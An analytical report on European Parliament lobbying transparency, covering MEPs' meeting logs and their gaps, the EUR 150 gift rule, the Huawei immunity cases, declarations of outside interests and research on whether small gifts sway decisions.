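Publication had already increased before the new duty applied. EU Matrix's *Since Qatar-gate MEPs’ disclosure of meetings with stakeholders booms*, written while the reform was still pending, reports a rise from 30,000 published meetings in late November 2022 to about 40,000. By then, 68% of Members had declared at least one. The Qatargate scandal and the expectation of stricter rules apparently persuaded some Members to start early. The previous term ended with 64,151 published meetings, so roughly 24,000 were added after that analysis, probably in less than a year and a half. It seems that the scandal started the increase and that the duty sustained it. The 2024 election may also have helped, because it brought in new Members who had never worked under the voluntary system.

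Party norms also matter, and were most visible when publication was voluntary. In April 2021, 70 of the 73 Greens had published meetings, compared with about 41% of the EPP and only nine of the 74 Members of Identity and Democracy, a far-right group that no longer exists. The two Irish Greens told The Irish Times that their party kept to stricter standards than Parliament required. One of them, Grace O'Sullivan, said her staff reported their meetings too, years before this became compulsory.

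Low numbers are harder to interpret for the far-right groups, because their Members may be hiding meetings or few lobbyists may be asking to see them. EU Matrix's *EU Policy Engagement Index* (2025) describes a combination of the two as most likely. Companies and campaign groups have less reason to visit a Member whose group rarely drafts laws. But Members of such groups can still publish their meetings. The Member with the most entries in the 2026 index, Sebastian Tynkkynen, belongs to the ECR, and his 742 entries make up about a fifth of that group's total. He is Finnish, so the national habit may matter more than the group in his case.

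The third explanation, the absence of penalties, cannot account for the differences between Members, because Finnish and Greek Members face the same possible penalties for an unpublished meeting, and in practice neither have had to fear any. The lack of enforcement may, however, explain why dozens of Members can still publish nothing. Parliament's Advisory Committee examined 11 cases in 2024, up from two in 2023, according to EU Matrix. Two cases from 2024 led to penalties, but both concerned omissions from declarations of interests.

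Publicity has partly replaced penalties. The Irish Members updated their logs after a newspaper called them. In Spain, the number of members of the national parliament's lower house who published their diaries rose from 34 to 106 after Civio reported that few did so. Reporters can get such results with little effort, but usually only from Members whose logs are empty. They are much less likely to call a Member who has published ten meetings out of fifty.

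The legal duty probably did the most to get Members to publish something, while party and national habits still seem to influence how much they publish. Parliament has not tried penalties, so it is unknown whether they would close the remaining gap.

### Why the counts do not give a compliance rate

The compliance rate is the percentage of meetings covered by the rule that were published. The logs show only the published meetings, so they aren't enough to calculate this rate. For example, if Members published 30,000 covered meetings in the first year, the rate would be 75% if they held 40,000 and about 33% if they held 90,000.

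The higher figure is possible. The average Finnish Member makes about 165 entries a year in the EU Matrix index. If all 720 Members met lobbyists that often, a full record would have about 119,000 entries a year, and the roughly 35,000 that Members publish would be only about 30% of it. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because Finnish Members may hold more meetings than Greek or Polish ones. We cannot tell from the logs how much of the gap exists because some Members hold fewer meetings and how much because they leave meetings unpublished.

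For the same reason, the number of published meetings can rise whether compliance improves, worsens or stays the same. Soler and Dell'Anna report that Members published 197 meetings on defence in the first year of the current term, compared with 78 in the previous five years. Part of the increase must come from the wider duty to publish. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine led the EU to spend far more on defence, which gave arms companies new reasons to meet Members. If lobbying on defence grew faster than publication, the share of meetings left unpublished could have risen.

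Rankings of individual Members have the same weakness. Teixeira and colleagues warn that their list of the Members with the most published meetings does not show who is most transparent, since a Member with 500 entries may have left out another 200 and be less transparent than one who published all 20 of their meetings.

MP of the Week tries to get closer to a true rate by using a different denominator, the number of laws and reports that each shadow rapporteur follows. It counts how many of these have at least one related meeting in the log. Daniel Freund, who has long campaigned for lobbying transparency, scores 3 out of 20. The website treats this measure as less reliable. A meeting counts only if the Member entered the official procedure code, and some of the files may have had no lobbying. Freund's low score is probably due more to missing codes than to unpublished meetings.

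Any publication rate would also cover only scheduled meetings, so a Member who published all of them would score 100%, however many conversations took place in corridors. The European Court of Auditors recommended in 2024 that the EU institutions also publish information on unscheduled meetings with lobbyists. *EU Parliament ban doesn't impact Amazon's meetings with lawmakers* (Kroet, 2025) reports a similar demand from Transparency International EU. This change would make the record more complete but compliance even harder to measure, because unplanned conversations leave no invitation or calendar entry to check against.

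The total number of meetings is unknown, and the closest substitute is the record of lobbyists entering Parliament's buildings. *62,684 entries a year* (Manickawasagar, 2026) reports that number of entries over twelve months. For more than 60% of visits by fossil fuel lobbyists, The Good Lobby found no declared meeting that it could link to the visit. Visits are an imperfect measure of meetings, because one visit may include several meetings or none.

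## What do the published logs leave out?

The logs omit some lobbying because the rule does not cover it, and Members describe much of the rest too vaguely to be useful to outsiders. Most of the known gaps are lawful, and there is little evidence of deliberate evasion.

### Vague subjects

Transparency International EU found in June 2025 that "Exchange of views" was among the most common subjects in the current term's logs, followed by "exchange" in several languages. Kergueno (2020), in *MEPs take steps towards lobby transparency and publish 10,000 meetings*, found that the most common subject at that time was "General exchange". He objected that lobbyists come with a political agenda rather than to exchange pleasantries.

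How much readers can learn from such an entry depends on the Member. If the rapporteur for a law on methane emissions has an "exchange of views" with an oil company a month before the vote, the topic is fairly obvious. The same words in the log of a Member who sits on three committees could refer to almost anything. Members could solve much of this problem by filling in the legislative procedure, but the Code sets no minimum level of detail, so a two-word subject is not a breach.

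Vague entries can also be innocent. A first meeting with a trade association may cover six laws, and an assistant who enters a month of meetings in one sitting may not remember what each was about. It would be more suspicious if a Member described meetings with charities in detail but wrote "exchange" for every meeting with a company. Researchers could check the logs for this pattern.

### Names that do not match the register

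Members can link a meeting to the organisation's entry in the Transparency Register or type a name themselves. In June 2025 they were still typing the name for about half of their meetings. In May 2026 Kergueno reported that only slightly over half of Members use the official names. The first figure is a share of meetings and the second is a share of Members, so comparing them does not show whether the practice has improved.

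Transparency International EU has found itself in the logs under its official name, "Transparency International liaison office to the EU", but also as "Transparency EU" and "TI Europe". A program that looks for exact matches would treat these as different organisations, though a person can see they are the same. Small differences in a name also affect searches of the register's data. Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a guide to the lobbying database LobbyFacts, warns users to search for "ExxonMobil" and not "Exxon Mobil".

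Any count of one company's meetings is therefore likely to be too low unless someone has cleaned up the names. The same problem affects comparisons between industry and campaign groups, because the logs do not contain the organisation's type, budget or clients. Researchers have to take these from the register, which requires matching names between the two sources.

The register also has errors. The European Court of Auditors found duplicate registrations and missing mandatory data. One lobbyist in the auditors' sample missed its annual update in 2020, was removed from the register, and returned a month later under a new number. Its earlier activities were no longer visible on the public website. Even a correct match can mislead readers about where an organisation comes from. Kergueno notes that Google's entry gives Ireland as its base because organisations may state the location of a subsidiary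 instead of their headquarters.

Typed names also make it harder to spot unregistered lobbyists. A registered company with a misspelled name looks the same in the data as a company that never registered. If an organisation is in fact unregistered, the public can see that a meeting took place but has no official record of who pays for the lobbying. According to the auditors, one organisation implicated in Qatargate was not on the register when it co-hosted a conference on Parliament's premises in June 2022. Parliament has since made registration a condition for co-hosting events, but Members may still meet unregistered lobbyists.

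There may be many such organisations. In 2025, 4,112 organisations joined the register, compared with hundreds a year for most of the previous decade. Kergueno attributes the increase largely to new rules that required organisations to register before more kinds of contact with the Commission and Parliament. Some may have only just started lobbying in Brussels, but many had probably lobbied for years without registering.

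### Unscheduled conversations

Members do not have to log chance conversations, and the auditors note that the EU institutions do not treat unscheduled phone calls or emails as meetings either. A lobbyist can therefore talk to a Member for twenty minutes after a panel discussion, email a proposed amendment that evening and phone the next morning without appearing in the Member's log. Only a rapporteur would eventually have to name the lobbyist, in the list of outside input.

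The Commission's definition has a similar gap. At the time of the audit, a conference call about EU policy counted as a meeting, but a phone call between two people did not. This spares officials from logging dozens of short calls, but it also makes it easy for a lobbyist to stay out of the log by phoning an official one-on-one.

Nobody knows how much lobbying happens in these ways, because it leaves no entry in the logs. Estimates have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often lobbyists are in the building.

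### Consultancies and trade associations

If the lobbyist at the dinner had worked for a consultancy, the Member's log might name only the consultancy. The register would narrow down the possible clients, because consultancies must give their clients' full names. But they have to list the revenue from each client, and the laws they worked on for it, only for the last completed financial year. A journalist who reads the log in March might learn that the consultancy has 30 clients, but not which of them it represented at the dinner. The consultancy won't have to disclose the details for that year until the year ends, when Parliament may already have voted.

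A leak suggests what a log can miss. DeSmog's *‘Divide and Conquer’* (2025) describes over 150 pages of documents from Teneo, a consultancy that coordinated a group of companies lobbying on Omnibus I, the directive that cut companies' sustainability duties. The group included Koch, Dow and JPMorgan Chase, according to SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that obtained documents about the group. Teneo planned how to get decision makers to adopt "the most extreme position", including deleting companies' climate duties. The group also wanted to remove provisions that let people sue companies in European courts.

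A log entry that named Teneo and gave the subject as "Omnibus I" would not show this plan or which company wanted which deletion. But companies may lawfully coordinate their lobbying, and a plan to do so is not evidence that anyone hid a meeting.

Trade associations cause a similar problem, because a company can seem almost inactive if researchers count only the meetings under its own name. Transparency International EU's *Pipelines of power* (2024) lists 60 meetings with the Commission for Shell but only three for Chevron. These counts don't show whether Chevron has less to discuss in Brussels or leaves more of its lobbying to associations and consultancies.

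Researchers try to correct for this by adding the meetings of a company's associates to its own. In June 2025, Transparency International EU counted more than 1,000 meetings in the first year of the current term between Members and seven large oil and gas companies or the networks they declare in the register. The Good Lobby reports that ExxonMobil, its consultancies and the associations it belongs to made more than 650 visits to Parliament in four months. These totals are best read as upper estimates of the companies' own lobbying, because associations have other members and consultancies have other clients. Many of the visits in The Good Lobby's count probably had nothing to do with ExxonMobil.

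Campaign groups can have undisclosed backers too. The auditors found that 1,207 of 3,529 registered NGOs and similar bodies declared that they represented only their own or their members' interests, which exempted them from disclosing their funding. This was presumably true for many of them, but the auditors saw a risk that others had chosen the category to avoid naming their funders. They found no evidence that the register's staff had systematically checked such declarations from before 2021.

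### Lobbyists' visits without a declared meeting

The best-known attempt to measure what the logs leave out comes from the campaign group Reclaim Finance. Writing for the group, Manickawasagar compared lobbyists' 62,684 entries to Parliament between August 2025 and July 2026 with the meetings that Members had published. Almost two thirds of visits by fossil fuel lobbyists matched no declared meeting. The Good Lobby reports a figure of over 60%, which comes from an earlier Reclaim Finance study of 16 weeks in late 2025. The later study also covers those weeks, so the two results are not independent.

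The Good Lobby concludes that much of the influence in Brussels happens outside the formal transparency rules. This may well be right, but an unmatched visit does not prove that anyone broke a rule or even spoke to a Member. Several people may enter for one meeting, and others come for a hearing or to see staff whom the Members' rule does not cover. The comparison used only Members' meetings, so even a meeting that one of Parliament's managers had properly declared would look unmatched.

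Suppose that lobbyists from one energy company enter the building ten times in a week:

| Day | Reason for the visit | Entries | Meetings that Members must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Three lobbyists see a rapporteur together | 3 | 1 |
| Tuesday | Two lobbyists see an assistant who is standing in for a Member | 2 | 1 |
| Wednesday | One lobbyist sees two Members separately | 1 | 2 |
| Thursday | Two lobbyists watch a committee hearing, one attends a panel discussion and one sees an adviser to a political group | 4 | 0 |
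| Total | | 10 | 4 |

The Members publish all four meetings, so everyone has obeyed the rules, but the share of entries without a matching meeting still depends heavily on the method. Subtracting the four meetings from the ten entries leaves 60% of visits unexplained. Matching by company and day gives 40%, because only Thursday's four entries have no meeting. If the rapporteur typed the company's name in an unusual way, a program might also miss Monday's meeting, and the share would rise to 70%, so a figure of almost two thirds is possible even when everyone obeys the rules.

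In Reclaim Finance's totals, private interests have about 28% more declared meetings per visit than NGOs, which complicates the idea that companies hide their meetings while campaign groups declare them. Private interests account for 67% of meetings with Members and at least 62% of visits, while NGOs account for 22% of meetings and 26% of visits. However, NGOs may come to more public events, and the fossil fuel industry may differ from other industries. A better test would use the same method to compare the unmatched share for fossil fuel lobbyists with the share for NGOs. If the two were similar, the result would reflect how people use the building more than anything peculiar to oil companies.

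The comparison can also miss informal lobbying. If a lobbyist arrives for one declared meeting and then stops four Members in the corridor, the visit counts as matched even though the corridor conversations went unrecorded.

Mismatches also occur in the other direction. Euronews (2025) found 19 meetings with Amazon that Members had listed as taking place in Parliament, even though Parliament had revoked the access badges of the company's 14 Brussels representatives. Consultants may have attended for Amazon, or Members may have recorded video calls as meetings in the building. Parliament's spokesperson confirmed that Amazon's staff could also still apply for visitor badges.

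Fossil fuel lobbyists were in Parliament on four days out of five, with an average of eight people a day. It is very unlikely that they all came only for hearings and declared meetings, so some of the unmatched visits very probably included informal lobbying, but the entry data cannot show how many. The comparison would be more informative if it left out visits that lobbyists declared were for official events. It would still have to separate meetings with political advisers and ordinary staff from meetings with Members.

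### Telling a lawful gap from evasion

Suppose an oil company's lobbyist enters Parliament and talks to a Member, who publishes nothing. They may have met by chance, in which case the Member had no duty to publish. They may have had an appointment that the Member's assistant forgot to log. The Member may have told the lobbyist to "drop by" without an appointment so that there would be nothing to publish. Or they may have made an appointment and agreed to keep it out of the log. The data look the same in all four cases, with a record of the lobbyist entering Parliament but no record of a meeting.

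Lawful gaps are the easiest to identify because anyone can find them by reading the rules, without examining the log entries. For example, phone calls and conversations with group advisers can go unlogged.

A late correction, such as the Irish Member Deirdre Clune's addition of 28 meetings, can suggest carelessness but doesn't prove it, because a Member who had hidden meetings on purpose could also blame an oversight. Inconsistent spellings of an organisation's name are stronger evidence of carelessness, especially when the organisation is a transparency campaign that the Member has no obvious reason to hide.

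To establish deliberate evasion, an investigator would need evidence of intent, such as a calendar invitation for a meeting that never appeared in the log, or a message asking someone to leave it out. Neither the meeting logs nor the entry data contain such evidence, but investigators can still use them to decide where to look. If a lobbyist repeatedly told Parliament's reception that they had come for a meeting, and no Member, manager or political group could account for the visits, Parliament would have good grounds to ask questions.

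### Objections to fuller logs

Members could link each meeting to the register and name the law they discussed with little effort. The serious objections are to proposals to cover more contacts, such as the auditors' recommendation that the EU institutions also publish unscheduled meetings where lobbying took place.

The burden of declaring scheduled meetings, one objection to publishing logs, seems small. EU Matrix counted almost 54,000 declarations by 662 Members over 21 months, or about four a month per Member. If each declaration took five minutes, that would be about 20 minutes a month, and an assistant could do most of the work.

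Unscheduled conversations would be much more work to log. A Member who speaks to fifteen people at a reception would have to remember who they were and decide which of them had been lobbying. Many Members would probably see no reason to log a chat over coffee. A duty to log only conversations about a specific law that the Member is helping to draft would be easier to follow and would still cover the contacts that matter most.

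Too much paperwork could also discourage useful contacts. EU Matrix argues that Members need to hear from industry, trade unions and campaign groups to find out whether a proposed law would work in practice. A Member with little time might respond to a heavier reporting duty by seeing fewer people, perhaps dropping small organisations first. Lobbyists might also move their conversations elsewhere, such as to bars, as one industry representative predicted when Parliament tightened its access rules.

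Members can also appeal to their free mandate. Under the text Parliament adopted in 2023, its transparency rules must not otherwise "prejudice or restrict Members in the exercise of their office". The free mandate is a stronger argument against limiting whom Members may meet than against making them publish whom they met. Parliament's lawyers once advised against compulsory publication on these grounds, but Parliament has since imposed it on every Member. But a Member who is quietly exploring a compromise with an organisation that party colleagues dislike may still cancel the meeting if those colleagues can read about it the next day. Delaying publication would protect such talks but leave rivals less time to respond before the vote.

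The strongest objection to publishing meetings is that it can expose confidential sources. An employee who tells a Member that a company is concealing a safety problem could lose their job if the conversation became public. An employee who acts alone is probably not an interest representative, so the Member would not have to log the meeting. But a charity or trade union that passes on the same information would be an interest representative, and its name in the log might let the company identify the employee. The Code lets Members withhold such a meeting if they declare it to Parliament's President. However, the President is also a politician, and a source who fears exposure may not want the President to know either.

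## Do the gift limit and the declarations of outside interests work?

The declarations work fairly well as a source of information, because they show who pays Members for outside work and, since the 2023 reform, how much. But there is little sign that they lead Members to give up paid work for organisations that lobby Parliament. The gift limit is harder to judge, because Members do not have to declare gifts below it and nobody knows how many they accept above it. It is also difficult to apply to hospitality. Research in other fields suggests that gifts worth far less than the EUR 150 limit can sway decisions.

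### What Members may accept

The European Parliament's Code of Conduct requires Members to refuse "any gifts or similar benefits" offered to them in their capacity as Members, except small courtesies and certain official gifts.

A small courtesy is a gift that has an approximate value of less than EUR 150 and follows "courtesy usage". A EUR 40 bottle of wine after a speech would qualify, but EUR 40 in cash probably would not. The article does not define courtesy and sets no yearly limit. A lobbyist who buys a Member an EUR 80 dinner every month spends EUR 960 a year, although each dinner is well under EUR 150.

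Official gifts are those that Members receive as a courtesy while representing Parliament, for instance on a visit to a foreign legislature. They have no maximum value, presumably because refusing a gift could offend the host, but Members must hand over any worth more than EUR 150 to Parliament's President. The 2023 reform slightly loosened this rule, since Members previously had to hand over official gifts of any value. Parliament amended the Code again in June 2025, but the European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament’s Rules of Procedure concerning the declaration of input* (2025) dealt with the rapporteur's list of outside input and did not change the gift article.

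The exception for travel and hotels at third parties' events also covers "subsistence expenses", which include meals, if the Member is invited and attends as part of the job. A free meal from a lobbyist could therefore fall under any of three rules. If it counts as a courtesy worth less than EUR 150, it is allowed and the Member does not have to disclose it. If it counts as a more expensive gift, it is forbidden. If it counts as a meal at an event, it may cost any amount, but the Member has to declare the event. A lobbyist who arranges a short talk at a dinner could plausibly call it an event.

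Italy's Chamber of Deputies has a simpler rule. Deputies there must make public any travel, accommodation or meals that someone else pays for, Euronews reports, although the Chamber's code is not binding.

### What the gift register contains

Parliament's public register lists the gifts that Members hand over or report. According to Euronews, Parliament keeps some of the gifts behind a locked door in Brussels, and visitors can see them only if a Member asks.

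The European Parliament's register for the current term lists 56 gifts that Members reported between August 2024 and December 2025. President Roberta Metsola received 24 of them, and 25 other Members received the remaining 32. More than 96% of Members have no entry.

Most of the gifts are souvenirs from foreign politicians and diplomats, such as a silk scarf from China's mission to the EU and a football jersey from Ukraine's parliament. A few came from businesses. L'Oréal gave a French Member shampoo and perfume, and Austria's railway company gave a model train to a vice-chair of the transport committee. The Irish Music Rights Organisation, which collects royalties for songwriters, gave more gifts than any other lobbyist. It gave portable radios to ten of Ireland's 14 Members. The register lists nothing from Huawei or from any AI developer.

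In the previous term, the register showed whether each gift was worth more or less than EUR 150 (European Parliament, 2023). The current register has no column for value, so readers have to guess. All ten radios are in the Members' own offices, which suggests that they cost less than the limit and that the Members reported them out of caution. The rule has sometimes worked as intended. When officials from Bahrain gave the German Member David McAllister a tablet worth more than EUR 150, he handed it over, according to The Parliament Magazine's *EU AMA*.

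Members sometimes declare gifts late. MaltaToday's *Dried sausage, pretzels, wine, and other diplomatic baubles among 142 gifts* reports that Metsola once declared 142 gifts together, at least 125 of them after the deadline. Her spokesperson said that by custom the deadline did not apply to the President. The current register shows that another Member took six months to report a replica of an Italian charity's award. These gifts were probably harmless, but the delays suggest that nobody treats the register as urgent.

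The register cannot show whether Members obey the gift limit, because it does not record the gifts they refuse, and a Member who secretly accepts an expensive gift is unlikely to report it. It is also a poor record of hospitality, because a dinner or a football match leaves no object to store.

### The Huawei case

In March 2025 Belgian police raided the homes and offices of Huawei lobbyists and parliamentary assistants whom they suspected of bribing Members. *New European Parliament corruption allegations* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2025) cites reports from that day that up to 15 current and former Members had received Huawei phones, football tickets or bank transfers in exchange for political positions. Prosecutors then asked Parliament to lift the immunity of four Members. Immunity protects Members from detention and legal proceedings in EU countries other than their own while Parliament is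 in session, and only Parliament can lift it.

On 16 June 2026 Parliament refused three of the requests and granted one. The three it refused concerned hospitality.

Daniel Attard, a Maltese Member, attended a football match in Brussels on 25 September 2024 with his assistant, a Huawei representative and two other people, according to the prosecutors' request. They watched from a box that Huawei had rented for EUR 45,000 a season, allegedly through an intermediary company and to make contact with Members. The European Parliament's *Request for the waiver of the immunity of Daniel Attard* (2026) notes that the prosecutors did not know what the evening had cost and that Attard does not appear to have declared it. He denies wrongdoing.

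Nikola Minchev, a Bulgarian Member, attended a match a month later in a box rented on the same terms, again in a party of five, and does not appear to have declared the cost either, according to the European Parliament's *Request for the waiver of the immunity of Nikola Minchev* (2026). Prosecutors also said he had attended a dinner with a Huawei executive that July.

Salvatore De Meo, an Italian Member, went to a restaurant dinner in June 2024 that Huawei allegedly organised and paid for. The European Parliament's *Request for the waiver of the immunity of Salvatore De Meo* (2026) again says that the cost was unknown and apparently undeclared. Prosecutors later added more serious allegations that De Meo had received a gift at the dinner and that Huawei had invested in his constituency in return for his public support for its technology.

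Parliament gave nearly the same reasons for all three refusals. It found a "flagrant scarcity of concrete elements" in the requests and said that the uncertainty could point to *fumus persecutionis*, a suspicion that someone has started a case in order to damage a politician. In Attard's case, prosecutors had also made further allegations in September 2025, but admitted in March 2026 that they had confused him with someone else. This error understandably made Parliament doubt the rest of the request, although it did not concern the football match.

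Parliament granted the request to waive the immunity of Fulvio Martusciello, another Italian Member. He was the first signatory of a February 2021 letter to three commissioners that supported access for companies such as Huawei to Europe's 5G networks. According to the European Parliament's *Request for the waiver of the immunity of Fulvio Martusciello* (2026), prosecutors allege that he received money for the letter through payments designed to hide their purpose, and that he tabled amendments in Huawei's interest. The arrest warrant mentions EUR 15,000 for the letter's author and EUR 1,500 for each co-signatory. Martusciello says that EUR 6,700 in transfers from a suspected intermediary repaid cash he had lent to a former aide.

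Parliament lifted Martusciello's immunity on 16 June, and the text it adopted is a better authority than an earlier report that he had kept it. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers voted to shield colleagues from Belgium’s Huawei corruption probe* (2026), published on 4 June, reported that Parliament had protected all four Members. But only the Legal Affairs Committee had voted by then, and it had recommended lifting Martusciello's immunity, according to Daniel Freund's *Huawei Scandal* (2026).

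Freund criticised the committee for weighing the evidence when its only task was to rule out political persecution. Prosecutors could not question the Members or gather key evidence until Parliament lifted their immunity, but Parliament wanted more evidence before lifting it. Still, a request that rests on attendance at one football match is not strong, and the prosecutors later withdrew their other allegations. Parliament's decisions on immunity do not establish whether the three Members who kept it did anything wrong, or whether Martusciello, who lost it, took a bribe.

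The decisions also do not settle whether anyone broke the gift rule. All three refusals mention that the Member apparently did not declare the hospitality, but that matters only if the match or dinner counted as a third party's event. If a seat was instead a courtesy worth less than EUR 150, there was nothing to declare. If it was a gift worth more, the Member should have refused it, whether or not they declared it.

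### How much is a seat in the box worth?

Even an honest Member might have struggled to apply the limit to the football match. The only known price is EUR 45,000 for the season, which has to be divided by the number of matches and by the number of people. Neither figure appears in Parliament's decisions, so the numbers of matches and seats in this table are purely illustrative:

| Matches in the season | People sharing the cost of each match | Cost per person |
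|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 (every seat) | EUR 225 |
| 30 | 12 (every seat) | EUR 125 |
| 20 | 5 (only those who came) | EUR 450 |
| 30 | 5 (only those who came) | EUR 300 |

A seat costs less than EUR 150 if the number of matches multiplied by the number of seats is more than 300. The invitation is therefore well over the limit with 20 matches and 10 seats, but a permissible courtesy with 30 matches and 12 seats.

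The bottom two rows divide the cost among the five people who prosecutors say were in the box. This is reasonable if the others wouldn't have been there without Huawei's invitation, and it puts the gift over the limit in both cases. One could also value the gift at the price of an ordinary ticket to the same match, which might well be under EUR 50, but an ordinary ticket doesn't include a private box. If the assistant's seat counts as part of the benefit to the Member, the value doubles.

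The Code requires only an "approximate value", and the gift article does not specify whether this means the cost to the giver, the market price or the benefit to the Member. The lobbyist also knows far more about the price than the Member does. Members can look up the price of a bottle of wine but not what a company pays for a hospitality box, especially if it rents the box through an intermediary.

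Parliament could reduce this problem by requiring hosts to state the value of any hospitality in writing, using a fixed method such as dividing the cost by the number of guests who came. It could also require Members to declare all hospitality from lobbyists, whatever it cost, which would make most valuations unnecessary. A complete ban on gifts from lobbyists would be simpler still. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov complains that, after the Qatargate scandal, Parliament missed the chance to stop Members from accepting gifts.

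A gift ban would have to allow coffee and sandwiches, or ordinary meetings would breach it. It could also exempt gifts from foreign officials, which make up most of the register's entries. Members seem to want stricter rules of some kind. In October 2026 they called for tighter and more harmonised standards on gifts and sponsored travel across the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for landmark anti-graft strategy targeting crime, crypto and lobbying ties*. But the joint ethics body that is meant to write such standards had still not met by 20 November, as Alemanno (2026) points out in *The EU Ethics Body is the next victim of Europe's New Right*.

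### Can small gifts sway decisions?

A EUR 150 limit makes sense if small gifts are harmless and large ones are not. Experiments give some reason to doubt this.

Malmendier and Schmidt (2017), in *You Owe Me*, had laboratory participants choose between two producers' products on behalf of a client. Participants earned the same whichever product they chose. In some rounds, one randomly selected producer could first give the participant a small gift. The gift carried no information about the product and no promise of more, so a participant who cared only about the client should have ignored it. But gifts strongly shifted choices towards the giver's product, even though recipients understood why they had received them. Malmendier and Schmidt conclude that people feel obliged to return a favour, even at a third party's expense. They also found that disclosing gifts or limiting their size may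 not prevent this.

The experiment isolates the effect of a gift unusually well, but the participants had little at stake and no party, voters or journalists to answer to. Studies of doctors cover professionals making real decisions. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) linked payments from American drug companies to almost 280,000 doctors' prescriptions of four heavily promoted brand-name drugs. About 95% of the payments were meals, worth less than USD 20 on average.

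Doctors who had received a single meal prescribed the promoted drug more often than doctors who had received none. Their odds of choosing it over its alternatives were 1.18 times as high for a cholesterol drug, 1.5 and 1.7 times as high for two blood pressure drugs, and 2.2 times as high for an antidepressant. Doctors who had received more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the drugs even more often.

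These figures do not show that the meals caused the prescriptions. Sales representatives may invite doctors who already like the drug. They also talk about the drug during the meal, so the information could matter more than the food. *Drug Firms’ Payments and Physicians’ Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2021) dealt with the first problem by following the same doctors over time. Doctors prescribed more of a drug in the months after a payment from its maker, and their prescribing had not been rising faster than other doctors' beforehand. This is fairly good evidence of a causal effect. The resulting fall in the quality of the drugs they chose, though, was too small to matter much to patients.

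Some evidence also suggests that restrictions help. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin et al., 2017) examined 19 American teaching hospitals that had restricted drug companies' sales visits and gifts. Compared with similar doctors elsewhere, doctors at these hospitals reduced the promoted drugs' market share by 1.67 percentage points, from an average of 19.3%. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the 11 hospitals that combined gift rules with limits on access and explicit enforcement, but at only one of the eight whose policies lacked at least one of these. A gift limit alone may therefore achieve little, and the European Parliament does little to enforce its own.

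It is uncertain how far these results apply to Members. A doctor can quickly switch to a similar drug and nobody will object, whereas a Member's vote on a major law depends on party, country and ideology, and a EUR 80 dinner is unlikely to change it. But lobbyists often want something smaller, such as a change to a definition in one article. A rapporteur's decision to agree to that is more like the doctor's, because few people would notice it.

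Gifts may also influence whom politicians agree to see. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and randomly varied whether the request revealed that the people attending were campaign donors. When it did, senior officials took part three to four times as often. The study shows that what someone has given politicians can affect access to them, though a gift such as a dinner would probably have a weaker effect than a campaign donation, because it doesn't help them win elections.

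### Members' paid outside work

Outside jobs can be worth far more to a Member than any dinner, and the rules on them mostly require disclosure. The Code bans paid lobbying directly linked to EU decision-making, but Parliament has no official list of what this covers. Members may otherwise take any job and earn any amount, as long as they declare it.

Members file a declaration of private interests at the start of the term and must report changes by the end of the following month. Besides current board memberships, shareholdings and paid work, it covers:

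- their occupations and board memberships in the three years before they took office;
- other relevant outside activities, paid or unpaid;
- money, staff or equipment from third parties for the Member's political activities;
- any other private interest that might influence the Member's work.

The EUR 5,000 threshold for paid work applies to the yearly total from all outside jobs, before tax. Members who earn more must name each organisation and describe the work, and Parliament publishes this on its website. The private declarations of assets also cover debts, and Members file them at the start and end of each term. These declarations might help investigators spot a Member who had become unaccountably rich, but they would be unlikely to reveal payments as small as those in the Huawei case.

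Members have a strong incentive to file a declaration of interests, because a Member who has not filed one cannot become a rapporteur, shadow rapporteur or committee chair. The Code has no equivalent rule for Members who never publish a meeting.

The 2023 reform also made the declarations much more informative. Members now have to give exact amounts for their income, which they used to report in broad bands. In Transparency International EU's *TI EU analysis exposes conflict of interest risk in European Parliament*, the total therefore ranged from EUR 3.5 million to EUR 11.2 million a year. But the reform relaxed one requirement. The EUR 5,000 threshold now applies to all paid work, including regular work, which members previously had to declare however little they earned from it.

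*New parliament, old habits* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2024) analysed the declarations early in the current term and found that 74% of Members had some outside activity and close to a third had at least one that paid. Those with paid activities together earned an estimated EUR 6.3 million a year, an average of about EUR 29,000 each. The average is misleading, because a few Members earn most of the money. According to Euronews, the Romanian Member Gheorghe Piperea alone earned about EUR 657,000, roughly a tenth of the total.

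The total is still an estimate. When Members did not state how often they received a payment, Transparency International EU (2024) counted it once a year, which may understate their income. Another 23 Members declared paid activities without giving an amount. One explained that his or her consultancy income would be known only at the end of the year, which is a fair reason to declare the figure late but not to omit it permanently.

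EUobserver notes that many of the activities are public roles with minimal pay. Others overlap closely with the Member's work in Parliament. One Member earned about EUR 120,000 a year as a consultant to the car industry while sitting on the committees for the environment, industry and the internal market. Another sat on the agriculture and environment committees and earned EUR 51,240 as president of the Bavarian Farmers' Association. Of the nearly 1,700 activities, 159 were with organisations on the Transparency Register.

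Parliament does not routinely check whether the declarations are true. It has acknowledged that it has "no mandate to investigate or check the content" and no legal basis for demanding supporting documents, though it can act if someone reports an error. Some countries check their own Members. France has an independent authority that can investigate French Members' declarations, and Romanian Members also have to file declarations at home. The high average income declared by Romanian Members could therefore partly reflect more careful reporting, though Piperea's earnings explain much of it.

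Another weakness is that Members decide for themselves whether an outside job creates a conflict of interest. The German Member Axel Voss drafted a committee opinion on the AI Act while sitting on an advisory board of Deutsche Telekom, according to Transparency International EU's *What jobs are MEPs doing on the side?*. *Revealed* (Schickler, 2024) reports that Voss denied this was a conflict of interest. The committee vote on rapporteurs with a conflict doesn't help in such a case, because a Member who sees no conflict won't declare one.

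Engelbrecht-Bogdanov proposes banning Members from any role, paid or unpaid, with organisations that seek to influence EU policy. Only about 9% of declared activities are with registered organisations, so most would still be allowed, including teaching, practising medicine and sitting on a town council. The main drawback is that the ban would also cover unpaid seats on the boards of charities and trade unions. A ban on paid roles alone would avoid this and still deal with the most worrying cases.

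### Does declaring a conflict of interest help?

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make biased advice worse, according to an experiment described in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Some participants estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from other participants who had examined the jars closely. The estimators earned more if they were accurate. Some advisers did too, but others earned more if the estimate was high. The experimenters disclosed this conflict to only some of the estimators.

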